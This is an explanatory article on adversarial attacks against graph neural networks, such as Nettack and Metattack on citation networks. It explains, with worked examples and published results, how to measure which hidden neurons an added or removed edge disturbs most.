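# Sensitive neurons in graph neural networks and their role in adversarial vulnerability

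## What are the neurons of a graph neural network, and how is the network attacked?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of things and the links between them, such as papers and citations or atoms and bonds. Like other neural networks, it passes its input through layers of hidden units, or neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer. GNNs are also vulnerable, like other neural networks, to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input that can cause the model to err. On a graph, that change may be a single added or deleted link.

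Sensitive neurons are the hidden units whose values change most under such an attack. The idea began with image-recognition networks, and it is appealing because if a few units account for most of the damage, stabilising them might be enough to protect the model. To ask whether GNNs behave this way, we first need to know what counts as a neuron in a GNN and what the attacker changes.

### Papers, citations and missing labels

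A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Most of this research relies on citation networks, in which each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation between two papers. Each paper also has a list of features, typically ones and zeros that record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it. In node classification, the model gets the labels of a few nodes and predicts the rest. Here the labels are the papers' fields, such as neural networks or theory, and the model predicts them from the papers' words and citations.

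Citations help because papers mostly cite papers in their own field. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), still the usual test subject, and measured how much citations help. With 20 labelled papers per field from the Cora dataset, the GCN classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly, while a comparable network without access to the citations classified 55.1% correctly. An attacker can exploit this reliance on citations, since a model that depends on a paper's neighbours will make mistakes when some of those neighbours are false.

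Three citation networks turn up again and again. These are their sizes as Kipf and Welling give them:

| Dataset | Papers (nodes) | Citation links (edges) | Features per paper | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |

Datasets with the same name can differ between studies, which makes reported accuracies hard to compare. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024), one of the few studies to look at neurons in GNNs, uses a version of Cora with 2,485 papers and a version of Citeseer with 2,110. The first attack papers used Cora-ML, a related network of 2,810 papers. All of these graphs are small and sparse. A paper in Cora has about four links on average, so one false link is a large share of the information the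 model has about that paper.

### The layer rule, and what a neuron is

A GCN layer performs one round of what Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls neighbourhood aggregation: each node combines its own numbers with a summary of its neighbours' numbers. In symbols the layer is

H′ = ReLU(Â H W)

- H is the layer's input, a table with one row per node. In the first layer it is simply the feature table, which for Cora has 2,708 rows and 1,433 columns.
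- W holds the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Multiplying H by W turns each node's row into a new and usually much shorter row. Every node uses the same W.
- Â encodes the graph. Its entry for two nodes v and u is zero if no edge joins them. If an edge does join them, or if v and u are the same node, the entry is 1/√(d(v)·d(u)), where d is the node's number of edges plus one. (The extra one stands for a link from each node to itself, which keeps the node's own features in the sum.) Multiplying by Â replaces each row with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours.
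- ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest as they are.
- H′ is the output, and becomes the H of the next layer.

The standard GCN has two such layers. In Kipf and Welling's citation experiments, the first produces 16 columns. The second produces one column per class and replaces ReLU with softmax, a function that converts each row into probabilities. Because the network aggregates twice, its prediction for a paper depends only on papers up to two links away.

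A neuron is one column of H′. The hidden layer of the Cora model thus has 16 neurons, each with 2,708 activations, one for every paper. The matching column of W defines the neuron and, in the first layer, contains 1,433 weights. These weights are the same for every paper, but they are applied to different inputs, namely the paper's own words and the words of the papers linked to it. A GCN takes the whole citation network as a single input, so a paper can affect its neighbours' activations, whereas in an image classifier one picture does not normally alter a neuron's activation on the next.

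To compute a neuron's activation at node v, the network first multiplies each node u's row of H by the neuron's weights, which gives a number m(u). It then sums Â(v,u)·m(u) over v and its neighbours and applies ReLU.

In an invented example, papers A and B link only to each other, and for some neuron m(A) = 1.0 and m(B) = 0.6. All the relevant entries of Â equal 1/2, so the activation is 0.8 at both papers. An attacker adds a link from A to a paper C, which previously had one other link and for which m(C) = −2.0. At A the sum becomes 1.0/3 + 0.6/√6 − 2.0/3, which is slightly below zero, so ReLU turns the neuron off there even though the network's weights have not changed. At B the activation falls from 0.8 to about 0.71, because A now has more links and each one counts for less. The activation does not change at any paper other than A, C and their direct neighbours.

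In the second layer, the disturbance reaches one link further and then stops. So saying that an attack "changed neuron 7" of a GNN is incomplete without specifying the set of nodes over which the change is measured. A neuron's activation could collapse at the one paper the attacker targeted, while its average change over all of Cora looks negligible.

### What the attacker changes, and when

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, classify attacks in several ways, including by timing, which matters most here. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the graph given to a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before the model trains on it.

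The distinction between evasion and poisoning is less clear for citation networks, because the unlabelled papers are normally part of the graph during training. An attacker who changes them also changes the training data. For this reason, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that poisoning is the more realistic case.

Evasion leaves W unchanged, so a neuron is the same function before and after the attack, and any difference in its activation comes from the altered graph or features. Poisoning changes W, which can change the neuron's activation at every node, including nodes far from any false link. If training restarts from new random weights, the neuron in column 7 of the new model may also be unrelated to the neuron in column 7 of the old one.

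Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack aims at particular nodes, such as an account that a fraud detector should flag, while an untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. A targeted attacker may edit the target's own links and features, or may edit only other nodes and let aggregation carry the effect to the target. Jin and colleagues call the indirect version an influencer attack, and it has no real counterpart in image recognition.

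The attacker can add or delete edges, alter features, or insert new nodes. In the layer rule, an edge change alters Â, while a feature change alters the first H and leaves Â unchanged. In the invented case, changing the words of paper C would alter m(C) and so affect C's neighbours, but every link would keep its weight. The perturbation budget limits the changes, either to a total number of flipped edges and feature entries or to a share of all edges. Zügner and colleagues found that edge changes moved their model's scores more than feature changes did, and that combining both was strongest, needing only about three changes to produce an error.

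In most of the attacks below, the attacker can see the graph and the known labels but not the weights of the target model. The attacker instead trains a substitute, called a surrogate model, and uses it to work out which changes to make.

### Nettack, Metattack and random edge changes

Nettack (Zügner et al., 2018) is a targeted attack. It chooses its changes using a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, whose class scores reduce to Â²XW, where X is the feature table. At each step, it makes the single edge or feature change that most favours a wrong class for the target node. It discards changes that would noticeably distort the distribution of links per node, or that would give a paper words unlikely to appear alongside its existing ones.

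Zügner and Günnemann (2019) introduced Metattack, an untargeted poisoning attack, in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. It treats the graph as a hyperparameter to optimize. The algorithm differentiates through the surrogate model's entire training run to estimate how flipping each possible edge would change the error after training. It then flips the edge estimated to do the most harm and repeats the process. Wu and colleagues, among others, call the attack Mettack.

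A random attack adds or deletes edges without any knowledge of the model. It is a useful control because any change to the graph does some harm, and a designed attack should do more. Papers use the term for different procedures. Wu and colleagues insert and delete edges at random, while the random baseline in the Nettack experiments links the target only to nodes of other classes, which requires some knowledge of the nodes' classes.

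Zügner and colleagues allowed Nettack two more changes than the target had links and then retrained the GCN. On Cora-ML, the share of target nodes it classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. The share fell only to 61% with the random baseline and to 67% when Nettack could edit only the target's neighbours. Metattack has a smaller effect, but across the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann used it to change 5% of the edges of Cora-ML, which raised a GCN's error over all unlabelled papers from 16.6% to 24.5%. About 80% of the changes were insertions, and most of those joined papers from different fields. Wu and colleagues found a smaller effect on their version of Cora, where Metattack at 5% of edges lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 69.7% and random changes at the same rate lowered it to 72.4%.

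Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a copy in which Metattack had modified a quarter of the edges, then swapped the weights. The clean weights reached 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the modified one, while the poisoned weights reached only 52% on the clean graph. These results show that nearly all of Metattack's harm occurs through training. The swap is an intervention on a GNN, but it replaces all the weights at once and so cannot single out particular neurons. Finding the neurons that Metattack disturbs therefore requires comparing two separately trained networks.

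### How vulnerable GNNs are now

The best current measurements come from *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), in which Ngo, Alom and colleagues reran the main attacks and defences under one protocol in about 453,000 training runs. They criticised most earlier studies for copying the Nettack experiments' method of choosing target nodes, which takes into account the model's confidence but not how many links a node has. They chose 50 targets that included the best-connected and least-connected nodes, all of which the model classified correctly before the attack. They also tuned each model as a practitioner would before attacking it.

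In this benchmark, GNNs were less fragile than the 2018 figures suggested, but still fragile. Changing one edge made a GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of its Cora targets under evasion, depending on which of six optimised attacks chose the edge, and between 29% and 33% under poisoning. A simple baseline that picks edges by node degree and features, without using any model, caused error rates of 13% and 15%, respectively. With five changes, error rates on Cora and Citeseer rose to around 70%. On Squirrel, a network in which linked nodes often belong to different classes, the strongest attack reached 70% by changing only one edge. These experiments again intervene on GNNs, but they change only the graph. Because the benchmark records final predictions, it shows that the altered edges cause the errors, but not which hidden units carry them.

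Defences helped considerably in the same tests. GNNGuard, which reduces or removes the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes, held the error from a single changed edge to about 5% under evasion and 6% under poisoning, averaged over the three citation networks. But most of those attacks were not designed to overcome GNNGuard, and an adaptive attack, one designed around the defence, could do better.

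The number of links a node has affects its vulnerability more than the early papers suggested. Without any defence, the best-connected targets in the citation networks had error rates of only 5% to 28%, while nodes with few links remained easy to attack. The 2018 experiments largely hid this difference because Nettack's budget grew with the target's number of links. A node with a hundred links received 102 changes, and even nodes of that size were nearly always misclassified. Under a fixed budget, the attacker has to outweigh all the genuine neighbours with a few false ones, which is often impossible at a well-connected node.

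## How is a neuron's sensitivity to attack measured?

A neuron's sensitivity to attack can be measured as the average change in its activation when attacked inputs replace clean ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed this measure for image classifiers in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. The formula can also be applied to GNNs, but this requires several choices that don't arise with image classifiers, and these can affect which neurons count as sensitive.

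### The average change under attack

In the networks that Zhang and colleagues studied, a neuron is a channel, meaning a filter that the network applies at every position of the image to produce a grid of numbers. They attacked each image x to get an altered copy x′, then ran both through the same trained network. If F(x) stands for all the numbers a neuron outputs for x, its sensitivity is

σ = (1/N) Σ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(x′ᵢ)‖₁ / dim F(xᵢ)

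- N is the number of pairs of clean and attacked images, and the sum runs over these pairs.
- ‖…‖₁ is the L1 distance. To compute it, take the difference at each position, ignore the sign and add up the results.
- dim F(xᵢ) is the number of positions. Dividing by it stops a neuron with a large grid from scoring higher just because it outputs more numbers.

Suppose a neuron outputs 1.0, 0, 0.5 and 0 for a clean image and 0.6, 0, 0.5 and 0.4 for the attacked copy. The L1 distance between the two outputs is 0.8, and dividing it by the number of positions, four, gives 0.2. The neuron's σ is the average of this value over all the images.

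Zhang and colleagues then rank the neurons in each layer by σ and call the top k sensitive. In their main experiments, k was a tenth of the layer. Because the ranking is relative, every layer has sensitive neurons, even one in which all neurons move by the same amount. How quickly σ falls down the ranking shows whether an attack is concentrated in a few neurons.

The ranking also depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues got different lists of sensitive neurons in the later layers of their image networks depending on which wrong class the attacker aimed for. σ also depends on the scale of the activations, which can differ between neurons for reasons unrelated to the network's predictions.

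σ measures an effect of the attack, but it does not show that the change in activation causes the wrong prediction. Establishing that requires intervening on the neuron itself.

### Dividing by the clean activation

Activations in one layer can be many times larger than in another, so σ is a poor guide to where in a network the disturbance grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined a sensitivity ratio, which divides each change by the size of the clean output:

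ratio = (1/N) Σ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(x′ᵢ)‖₁ / ‖F(xᵢ)‖₁

A ratio of 0.1 means that the attack changed the neuron's output by a tenth of its clean size, on average. The ratio becomes enormous when the clean output is close to zero. If a neuron's clean outputs for one image add up to 0.01 and the attack changes them by 0.5, the ratio for that image is 50. One such image among a hundred adds 0.5 to the average.

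ReLU makes small clean outputs common because it replaces every negative number with zero. Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio before and after ReLU in VGG-16, a standard image classifier they trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10. In layer 12, at perturbation size 2, the average ratio was 1.09 before ReLU and 20.60 after. They concluded that ReLU layers amplify the error.

The jump must instead come from a smaller denominator, because ReLU cannot widen the gap between two numbers. It preserves the gap if both are positive and narrows or closes it otherwise. The results for other perturbation sizes are consistent with this explanation. Before ReLU, the ratio in layer 12 rises steadily from 0.83 at size 1 to 1.54 at size 8. After ReLU, it rises from 5.43 at size 1 to 20.60 at size 2, then varies between 17 and 21, as one would expect if a few neurons with outputs near zero dominated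 the average.

After ReLU, the ratio is also lopsided, because it is exactly 1 for a neuron that the attack turns off completely but has no upper limit for one that the attack turns on. In the earlier example of papers A and B, the false link from A to C lowered a neuron's activation at A from 0.8 to zero. The ratio at A is only 1, even though no attack could have lowered the activation further.

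The ratio is undefined when the clean output is exactly zero. This would happen often in a GNN if the ratio were computed node by node, since a ReLU neuron typically outputs zero at many nodes. *Reachability is not enough* (2026), a study of how far information travels in GNNs, has a similar problem with its normalised measures, and records such cases separately as "zero influence" instead of dividing.

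### Which nodes to average over

Applying σ to a GNN requires deciding what counts as a sample. In an image classifier, every position in a neuron's output belongs to the image being classified, but in a citation network each position is a paper with its own prediction, and the attacker may target only one.

For a GCN on Cora, the sample can be the whole graph. N is then 1, because there is a single pair of clean and attacked graphs, and dim F is 2,708, the number of papers, so σ is the average change over all papers. If each sample is a node, dim F is 1 and N is the number of nodes the researcher includes. In a dataset of separate graphs, such as molecules, each graph can be a sample, and dividing by its number of nodes keeps the largest molecules from dominating σ.

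The choice of nodes makes a large difference to σ. The false link in the example lowered the neuron's activation by 0.8 at A and by about 0.09 at A's neighbour B. If the neuron stays at zero at C and at C's other neighbour, D, then σ is 0.8 at A alone, 0.22 over the four papers that the link could affect, and 0.0003 over a graph the size of Cora.

The choice of nodes can also change how neurons rank. A second neuron whose activation changes by 0.3 at each of the four papers would be less sensitive than the first neuron at A (0.3 against 0.8) but more sensitive on average over the four papers (0.3 against 0.22). Including the rest of the graph lowers both averages but keeps their order, because neither neuron's activation changes anywhere else.

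For a targeted attack such as Nettack, it makes sense to measure sensitivity at the target node and its neighbours, whose hidden activations feed into its prediction. For an untargeted attack such as Metattack, an average over all the test nodes better reflects what the attacker is trying to damage. Researchers can also report sensitivity at more than one level. For example, *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) defines its measure, which concerns distance rather than attacks, for each node, then averages it over a graph and over a dataset. σ has to exclude any nodes the attacker inserts, because they have no clean activation to compare with.

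### When the network retrains

All of this assumes an evasion attack. Under poisoning, F itself becomes a different function.

Wu and colleagues restate Zhang's formula in their study of GNNs, but they do not specify whether a sample is a node or a graph. In their experiments, which use poisoning, they find sensitive neurons by comparing a GCN's weights before and after the attack instead of using the formula. Under evasion, this weight difference would be zero for every neuron, however much its activations changed. Even under poisoning, the weight difference and the formula can give different results. For instance, in the first layer of a citation model, a large change in the weight for a rare word affects only the papers that contain the word and their direct neighbours.

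Comparing two trained networks is also difficult because the order of their columns is arbitrary, so columns in the same position may not correspond. In a two-layer GCN, swapping two columns of the first weight table and the matching two rows of the second leaves every prediction unchanged on any graph. Jing, Hong and Tao (2024) argue in *Deep Graph Mating* that mismatched neurons do more harm when combining GNNs than when combining image networks, because each node adds up the resulting errors from all its neighbours.

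The usual remedy is to match the neurons before comparing them. *Convergent Learning* (2015) describes matching neurons whose activations are correlated. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns ordinary feed-forward networks, matches neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights.

Matching neurons before averaging the weights of two GNNs only partly prevents the increase in error. In *Fusion of Graph Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, Ormaniec, Vollenweider and Hoskovec (2025) trained two GCNs to predict a chemical property of molecules and averaged their weights. Each GCN had an average error of 0.42. Averaging the weights column by column raised the error to 2.21, while matching the neurons first gave 1.12. The experiment intervened on GNNs but involved no attack. The remaining error suggests that many neurons had no close counterpart in the other network, though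 averaging can also increase error in other ways.

The difficulty may vary between datasets. *Unveiling Mode Connectivity in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) blended the weights of separately trained GCNs in varying proportions. The blended networks performed almost as well as the originals on Cora and Citeseer, but their performance dropped sharply on Squirrel and on Coauthor-CS, a network of researchers. The Cora result is encouraging for comparisons between retrained models, but good performance after blending does not prove that individual neurons match.

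A careful poisoning study would therefore start both networks from the same random weights and match their neurons after training. It would also train a third network on the clean graph from a different random start, to show how much neurons differ without an attack. Running the clean and poisoned networks on the same graph would then separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the altered edges.

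### How far a neuron must move to change the prediction

Zhang's neuron sensitivity measures how much an attack changes a neuron's output, but not how much that neuron affects the prediction. Suri and Evans (2020) set out to measure that effect in image classifiers in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*. They define a neuron's sensitivity, Δ, as the smallest change to its output that makes the network misclassify a given input. A larger Δ means a less sensitive neuron, the reverse of Zhang's scale.

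Computing Δ requires no attack on the input. Suri and Evans see this as an advantage and criticise earlier work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, for assuming a particular kind of attack. They also used Δ to design attacks that work through a single neuron.

For a neuron that feeds directly into the class scores, the calculation is simple:

Δ = (score of true class − score of rival class) / (w_rival − w_true)

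Here w_true and w_rival are the neuron's weights for the two classes. The numerator is the gap that the change has to close, and the denominator is how much of it each unit of activation closes. If the gap is 2.0, w_true is 0.5 and w_rival is −0.3, the result is −2.5, so the activation has to fall by 2.5. (The definition ignores the sign and, with several rival classes, uses the one that requires the smallest change.)

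However, the required change may be impossible. For example, a ReLU neuron with an activation of 0.8 cannot fall by 2.5. Suri and Evans found a related problem in adversarially trained image classifiers, whose training included attacked images. About 100 of the 512 neurons they ranked hardly varied across the dataset, so no input was likely to move them as far as Δ required.

Applying Δ to a GCN again requires a choice of which nodes to include, because the final layer combines neighbouring papers' activations before computing the scores. Before the attack in the example, A and B each contribute half of the sum at A. Changing the neuron's activation only at A therefore has half the effect of changing it equally at both papers, so it would have to fall by 5.0 at A alone. If it changes by the same amount at both, the required fall is again 2.5.

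A neuron's activation can change a lot under attack and still have little influence on the prediction, so it is useful to consider the change and the influence together. This can be done exactly in the last hidden layer of a GCN, because the class scores are weighted sums of the neurons' combined activations. Suppose the example neuron has the weights given above and A's true class leads by 2.0. Before the attack, the neuron's combined activation at A is 0.8. After the false link is added, it is about 0.29, all of which comes from B. The drop of 0.51, multiplied by the weight difference of 0.8, reduces the lead by 0.41. Although the attack has switched the neuron off at A, the neuron supplies only about a fifth of the change needed to flip the prediction.

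### From input to output

Jacobian probing measures how strongly the network's output responds to its input, without measuring the neurons themselves. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives, each giving the rate at which one output changes as one input feature changes. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, reduces the table to a single number.

*Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists* (Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2026) applies this to GNNs that analyze electronic circuits, where the nodes are logic gates and the edges are the connections between them. The method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The paper considers a model robust if the norm is below 1 and highly vulnerable if it is above 3.

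They also changed the input features deliberately and counted how many predictions flipped. One task was to identify a gate's type, and another was to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden inside legitimate ones. Some of their results were:

| Task | Model | Average Jacobian norm | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan detection, single gates | GCN | 1.48 | 84% |
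| | HW2VEC | 1.47 | 46.5% |
| | TrojanSAINT | 3.96 | 72% |
| Trojan detection, whole circuits | GCN | 0.0001 | 28.6% |
| | HW2VEC | 0.0001 | 78.6% |
| | TrojanSAINT | 0.0001 | 92.9% |
| Gate type | GCN | 5.72 | 30.7% |
| | GraphSAINT | 30.62 | 35.7% |

The norm was a poor predictor of flips. In the single-gate Trojan task, the GCN and HW2VEC had almost the same norm, but the GCN's predictions flipped nearly twice as often. For whole circuits, all three models looked extremely stable by their norms, but two of them changed most of their predictions. That test used only 14 circuits, so 28.6% means four of them. One reason for the mismatch is that a derivative describes a very small change, while these tests allowed much larger ones. Another is that the norm does not measure how close a prediction already is to the boundary between two classes. Karn and colleagues recommend using several measures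 together. Their tests change the input features of GNNs, not the edges, and do not examine individual neurons.

*Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) describes an "influence score", the norm of the derivatives of one node's hidden activations with respect to another node's input features. Restricting the score to one column of the hidden layer would show how strongly a single neuron responds, for example, at paper A to the words of paper B in a citation graph, without having to choose an attack.

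Even so, a derivative would not describe the most common attacks on graphs, which add or remove edges. An edge is either present or absent, and adding one also changes the weight of the existing links at both ends. A derivative can estimate the effect of this change, but the estimate can be badly wrong, especially if a ReLU switches on or off along the way. For inputs that cannot change gradually, *Reachability is not enough* replaces the derivative with the effect of an actual substitution. The equivalent for an edge attack is σ, which is measured by flipping the edge, running the network again and recording how far each neuron moves.

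## Why does one changed edge move some neurons more than others?

When an attacker changes one of a node's edges, every neuron in the layer receives the same altered summary of that node's neighbourhood. The neurons move by different amounts because each multiplies the summary by its own weights. If the trained network's weights stay fixed, a short calculation shows how much each neuron moves.

### From a changed edge to a changed activation

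The earlier examples multiplied each node's features by a neuron's weights, then added the results over the neighbourhood. Adding the features first gives the same answer and separates the part the attacker controls from the weights, which training has fixed. Let a be the aggregated features of node v, the weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours'. If w_j is neuron j's weight vector, which is its column of W, then the neuron's input at v is a·w_j, the sum of the products of matching entries. ReLU turns that input into the activation.

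If the attack changes a by a vector d, the neuron's input changes by

d·w_j = ‖d‖ ‖w_j‖ cos θ

- ‖d‖ is the length of d, which is the same for every neuron in the layer.
- ‖w_j‖ is the length of the neuron's weight vector.
- θ is the angle between the two vectors.

A neuron's input therefore changes most when its weight vector is long and points along d or directly against it. A neuron whose weight vector is at a right angle to d doesn't move, however large the disturbance.

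ReLU can reduce the change in a neuron's input but not enlarge it, and removes it completely if the input is negative both before and after the attack. The neuron's activation therefore changes by at most ‖d‖ ‖w_j‖. This bound is one reason to limit a network's weights as a defence, as *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) does.

### Four neurons and one false link

Suppose that node v and its only neighbour, u, both have the features (1, 0), meaning that each paper contains the first of two words but not the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, the layer takes a plain average over v and its neighbours. The attacker links v to a node c with the features (0, 1). The average at v moves from (1, 0) to (2/3, 1/3), so d is (−1/3, 1/3). Four neurons with different weights respond as follows:

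| Neuron's weights | Input before | Input after | Activation before | Activation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | +1/3 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally long, but only (1, −1) is parallel to the change the attack makes. The (1, 1) neuron gives both words equal weight, so swapping some of one for the other doesn't change its input. The inputs of the (0, 1) and (−1, 0) neurons both rise by 1/3, but the (−1, 0) neuron's input is still not positive, so ReLU keeps its output at 0.

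A hidden change can still matter if the attacker can change more edges. A neuron with the weights (−1, 2) has an input of −1 before the attack and 0 after one false link. Its activation is zero both times, so the neuron looks stable when measured after one link. A second false link to a node like c would move the average to (1/2, 1/2) and the neuron's input to 1/2, switching it on.

ReLU also causes problems for attackers who use derivatives to choose their changes. The (0, 1) neuron starts with an input of exactly zero, where software usually sets the derivative of ReLU to zero, so an attacker relying on it would expect no movement. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in attacks on GCNs by averaging the derivatives over intermediate graphs in which edges are only partly present. When they attacked 100 randomly chosen nodes in the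 Cora dataset, the GCN still classified 4% of them correctly under attacks using ordinary derivatives and none under attacks using the averaged ones.

### Why attackers link dissimilar nodes

The example also shows what makes d large. Let n be the number of nodes in the average, including v. Adding a neighbour with features x changes the average by

d = (x − a) / (n + 1)

and removing a neighbour with features x changes it by

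d = (a − x) / (n − 1)

The effects of adding and removing a link both depend on how far x is from the existing average. In a citation network, most of a paper's neighbours are close to that average, so removing one has little effect. In the example, removing u would change nothing at v. An attacker who adds a link can choose from thousands of papers, including some with no words in common with v. This helps explain why most of Metattack's changes were links added between papers from different fields.

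Changing a word usually has less effect than adding a link. If the attacker changes one word in a neighbouring paper, only one entry of d is nonzero, and each neuron's input changes by a fraction of a single weight. A new link can make many entries nonzero at once. Wu, Wang and colleagues used this to explain their finding that changing features alone generally failed to change a GCN's prediction.

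They were also among the first to document how often attackers link dissimilar nodes. They measured the similarity of two papers with the Jaccard score, which is the number of words in both papers divided by the number in at least one. After an attack on Cora-ML, the targets had many more neighbours with low scores. In one case, Nettack attacked a paper with three links by removing a link to a paper with a score of 0.113 and adding links to two papers that shared no words with the target. Nettack could also have changed the target's words, but it did not.

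An experiment by Wu, Wang and colleagues supports the idea that these links cause much of the damage. They deleted every edge between papers with no words in common and then trained the GCN. Without the deletions, the GCN correctly classified at most 2.5% of 40 target nodes in Cora-ML under each of four attacks. With them, it correctly classified between 60% and 77.5%, while its accuracy on the clean graph barely changed (80.9% without the deletions and 80.7% with them). The attacks were not adapted to the deletion rule, and the experiment did not measure hidden neurons.

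The pattern is different in networks where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. According to *GJDNet* (2026), attacks tend to invert the local pattern of connections in both kinds of network. The formula for d suggests why, since the disturbance depends on how far the new neighbour is from the neighbourhood's average, not from v itself. If most of v's neighbours are unlike it, linking v to a similar node may move the average more than linking it to another dissimilar one.

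### Why nodes with few links are exposed

The n + 1 in the formula means each false neighbour counts for less as the number of genuine neighbours grows. If v had nine neighbours with the features (1, 0) instead of one, the same false link would move the average only to (10/11, 1/11). The (1, −1) neuron would then change by 2/11 instead of 2/3.

In a GCN, the link weights need not add up to one, so a node's degree (its number of links) has a slightly different effect. The table below shows the activation of the (1, −1) neuron at v before and after the attack. The GCN values apply when v's genuine neighbours have no other links and c had one link before the attack.

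| Layer | One genuine neighbour | Nine genuine neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 → 0.33 | 1 → 0.82 |
| GCN weights | 1 → 0.41 | 2.11 → 1.84 |

With GCN weights, having more neighbours protects v in two ways, because the genuine signal grows while the false neighbour's contribution shrinks. The drop falls from 59% of the clean activation to 13%. In absolute terms it only falls from 0.59 to 0.28, so a measure such as σ, the average change in activation, understates how much safer the well-connected node is. (The (1, 1) neuron is no longer perfectly still either. With one genuine neighbour, it rises from 1 to 1.07.)

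The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues shows the same trend in final predictions. They averaged the error rates of four undefended GNNs under three of the strongest evasion attacks:

| Links at the target node | Error rate on Cora | Error rate on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The decline is uneven, and the error on Cora rises again to 47% for nodes with 12 links, though results for those nodes vary widely. The gap also appears when attackers change features instead of edges. These attacks succeed on average 95% of the time on low-degree nodes and 12% of the time on high-degree ones. These comparisons are correlational, since nodes with many links may differ in other ways that make them easier to classify.

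Degree cannot fully explain the difference. Nodes in Squirrel have more than 40 links on average, yet the strongest attack in the benchmark usually needed to change only one edge to fool a GCN on that dataset. A small disturbance is enough if the true class scores only slightly higher than another class, which may be common in a network where a node's neighbours are weak evidence of its class.

The degree of the false neighbour matters too. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, score a possible link between u and v as

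score = dissimilarity(u, v) / √((N_u + 1)(N_v + 1))

where N is the number of links a node has before the attack, plus one for its link to itself. The fraction 1/√((N_u + 1)(N_v + 1)) is the weight that a GCN would give the new link. They calculate dissimilarity from the class probabilities that a GCN assigns to the two nodes. For a simplified one-layer GCN on a network where neighbours share a class, they prove that targets with few links are easier to attack and that false neighbours with few links do more harm.

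They then tested the score in evasion attacks on GCNs, allowing as many new links as each target already had. Adding the highest-scoring links made the model misclassify 75% of the Cora targets, compared with 90% for Nettack. The success rate rose to 94% when they used the score only to make a shortlist, then chose the links that most reduced the probability of the true class. The size of the disturbance therefore helps identify the best link, but it doesn't account for how the network's weights turn that disturbance into a prediction.

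The shortlist attack chose false neighbours with an average of 1.7 links on Cora, where the average node has 4.1. This preference is partly built in, because the score that produces the shortlist favours nodes with few links. However, a simple attack by Ngo and colleagues that adds links to well-connected nodes generally did better than adding and deleting edges completely at random.

### How a second layer spreads the change

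A well-connected false neighbour may be more dangerous in a two-layer GCN than the one-layer proof implies. Its link to the target has a low weight, but its hidden activations can be large because it sums inputs from more neighbours. In the GCN table above, the clean activation was 2.11 at the node with nine neighbours and 1 at the node with one. Larger activations can offset the lower weight when the second layer combines them.

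The second layer also spreads the disturbance to nodes whose own links have not changed. In the plain-average example, the attack does not change u's first-layer activations, but the second layer averages them with v's. For the (1, −1) neuron, the activations at u and v are 1 and 1/3 after the attack, so the average at u falls from 1 to 2/3.

The false link affects v twice. It lowers v's own activation in the first layer, then brings c's activation into the average in the second. Suppose c has one other neighbour, with the same features as c. The (1, −1) neuron then outputs 0 at c, and its average over v, u and c is (1/3 + 1 + 0)/3, or 4/9. If c affected v only through the first layer, the average would be 2/3.

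Second-layer neurons follow the same rule as first-layer neurons, but they respond to changes in hidden activations instead of changes in features. At v, the averaged activation of the (1, −1) neuron falls by 5/9 and that of the (0, 1) neuron rises by 1/3. A second-layer neuron that gives them weights of 3 and 5 would not move, because the two changes cancel (−5/3 + 5/3 = 0). If the weights were 3 and −5, the changes would add up to −10/3. A second-layer neuron's sensitivity therefore depends on how its weights combine the changes in the first layer.

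### When a large change does no harm

How far a neuron moves also depends on the scale of its weights, which is arbitrary. Doubling the (1, −1) neuron's weights to (2, −2) doubles its activation on every input, so the false link now lowers it by 4/3 instead of 2/3. If the weights that the next layer applies to this activation are also halved, the model makes the same predictions as before on every graph, clean or attacked, but the neuron's σ is still doubled.

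This works for any positive factor, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. If the neuron has a bias, a constant added to its input, the bias must be scaled by the same factor. It works in a GCN because the link weights do not depend on the neuron's activations, so the factor passes through the aggregation unchanged.

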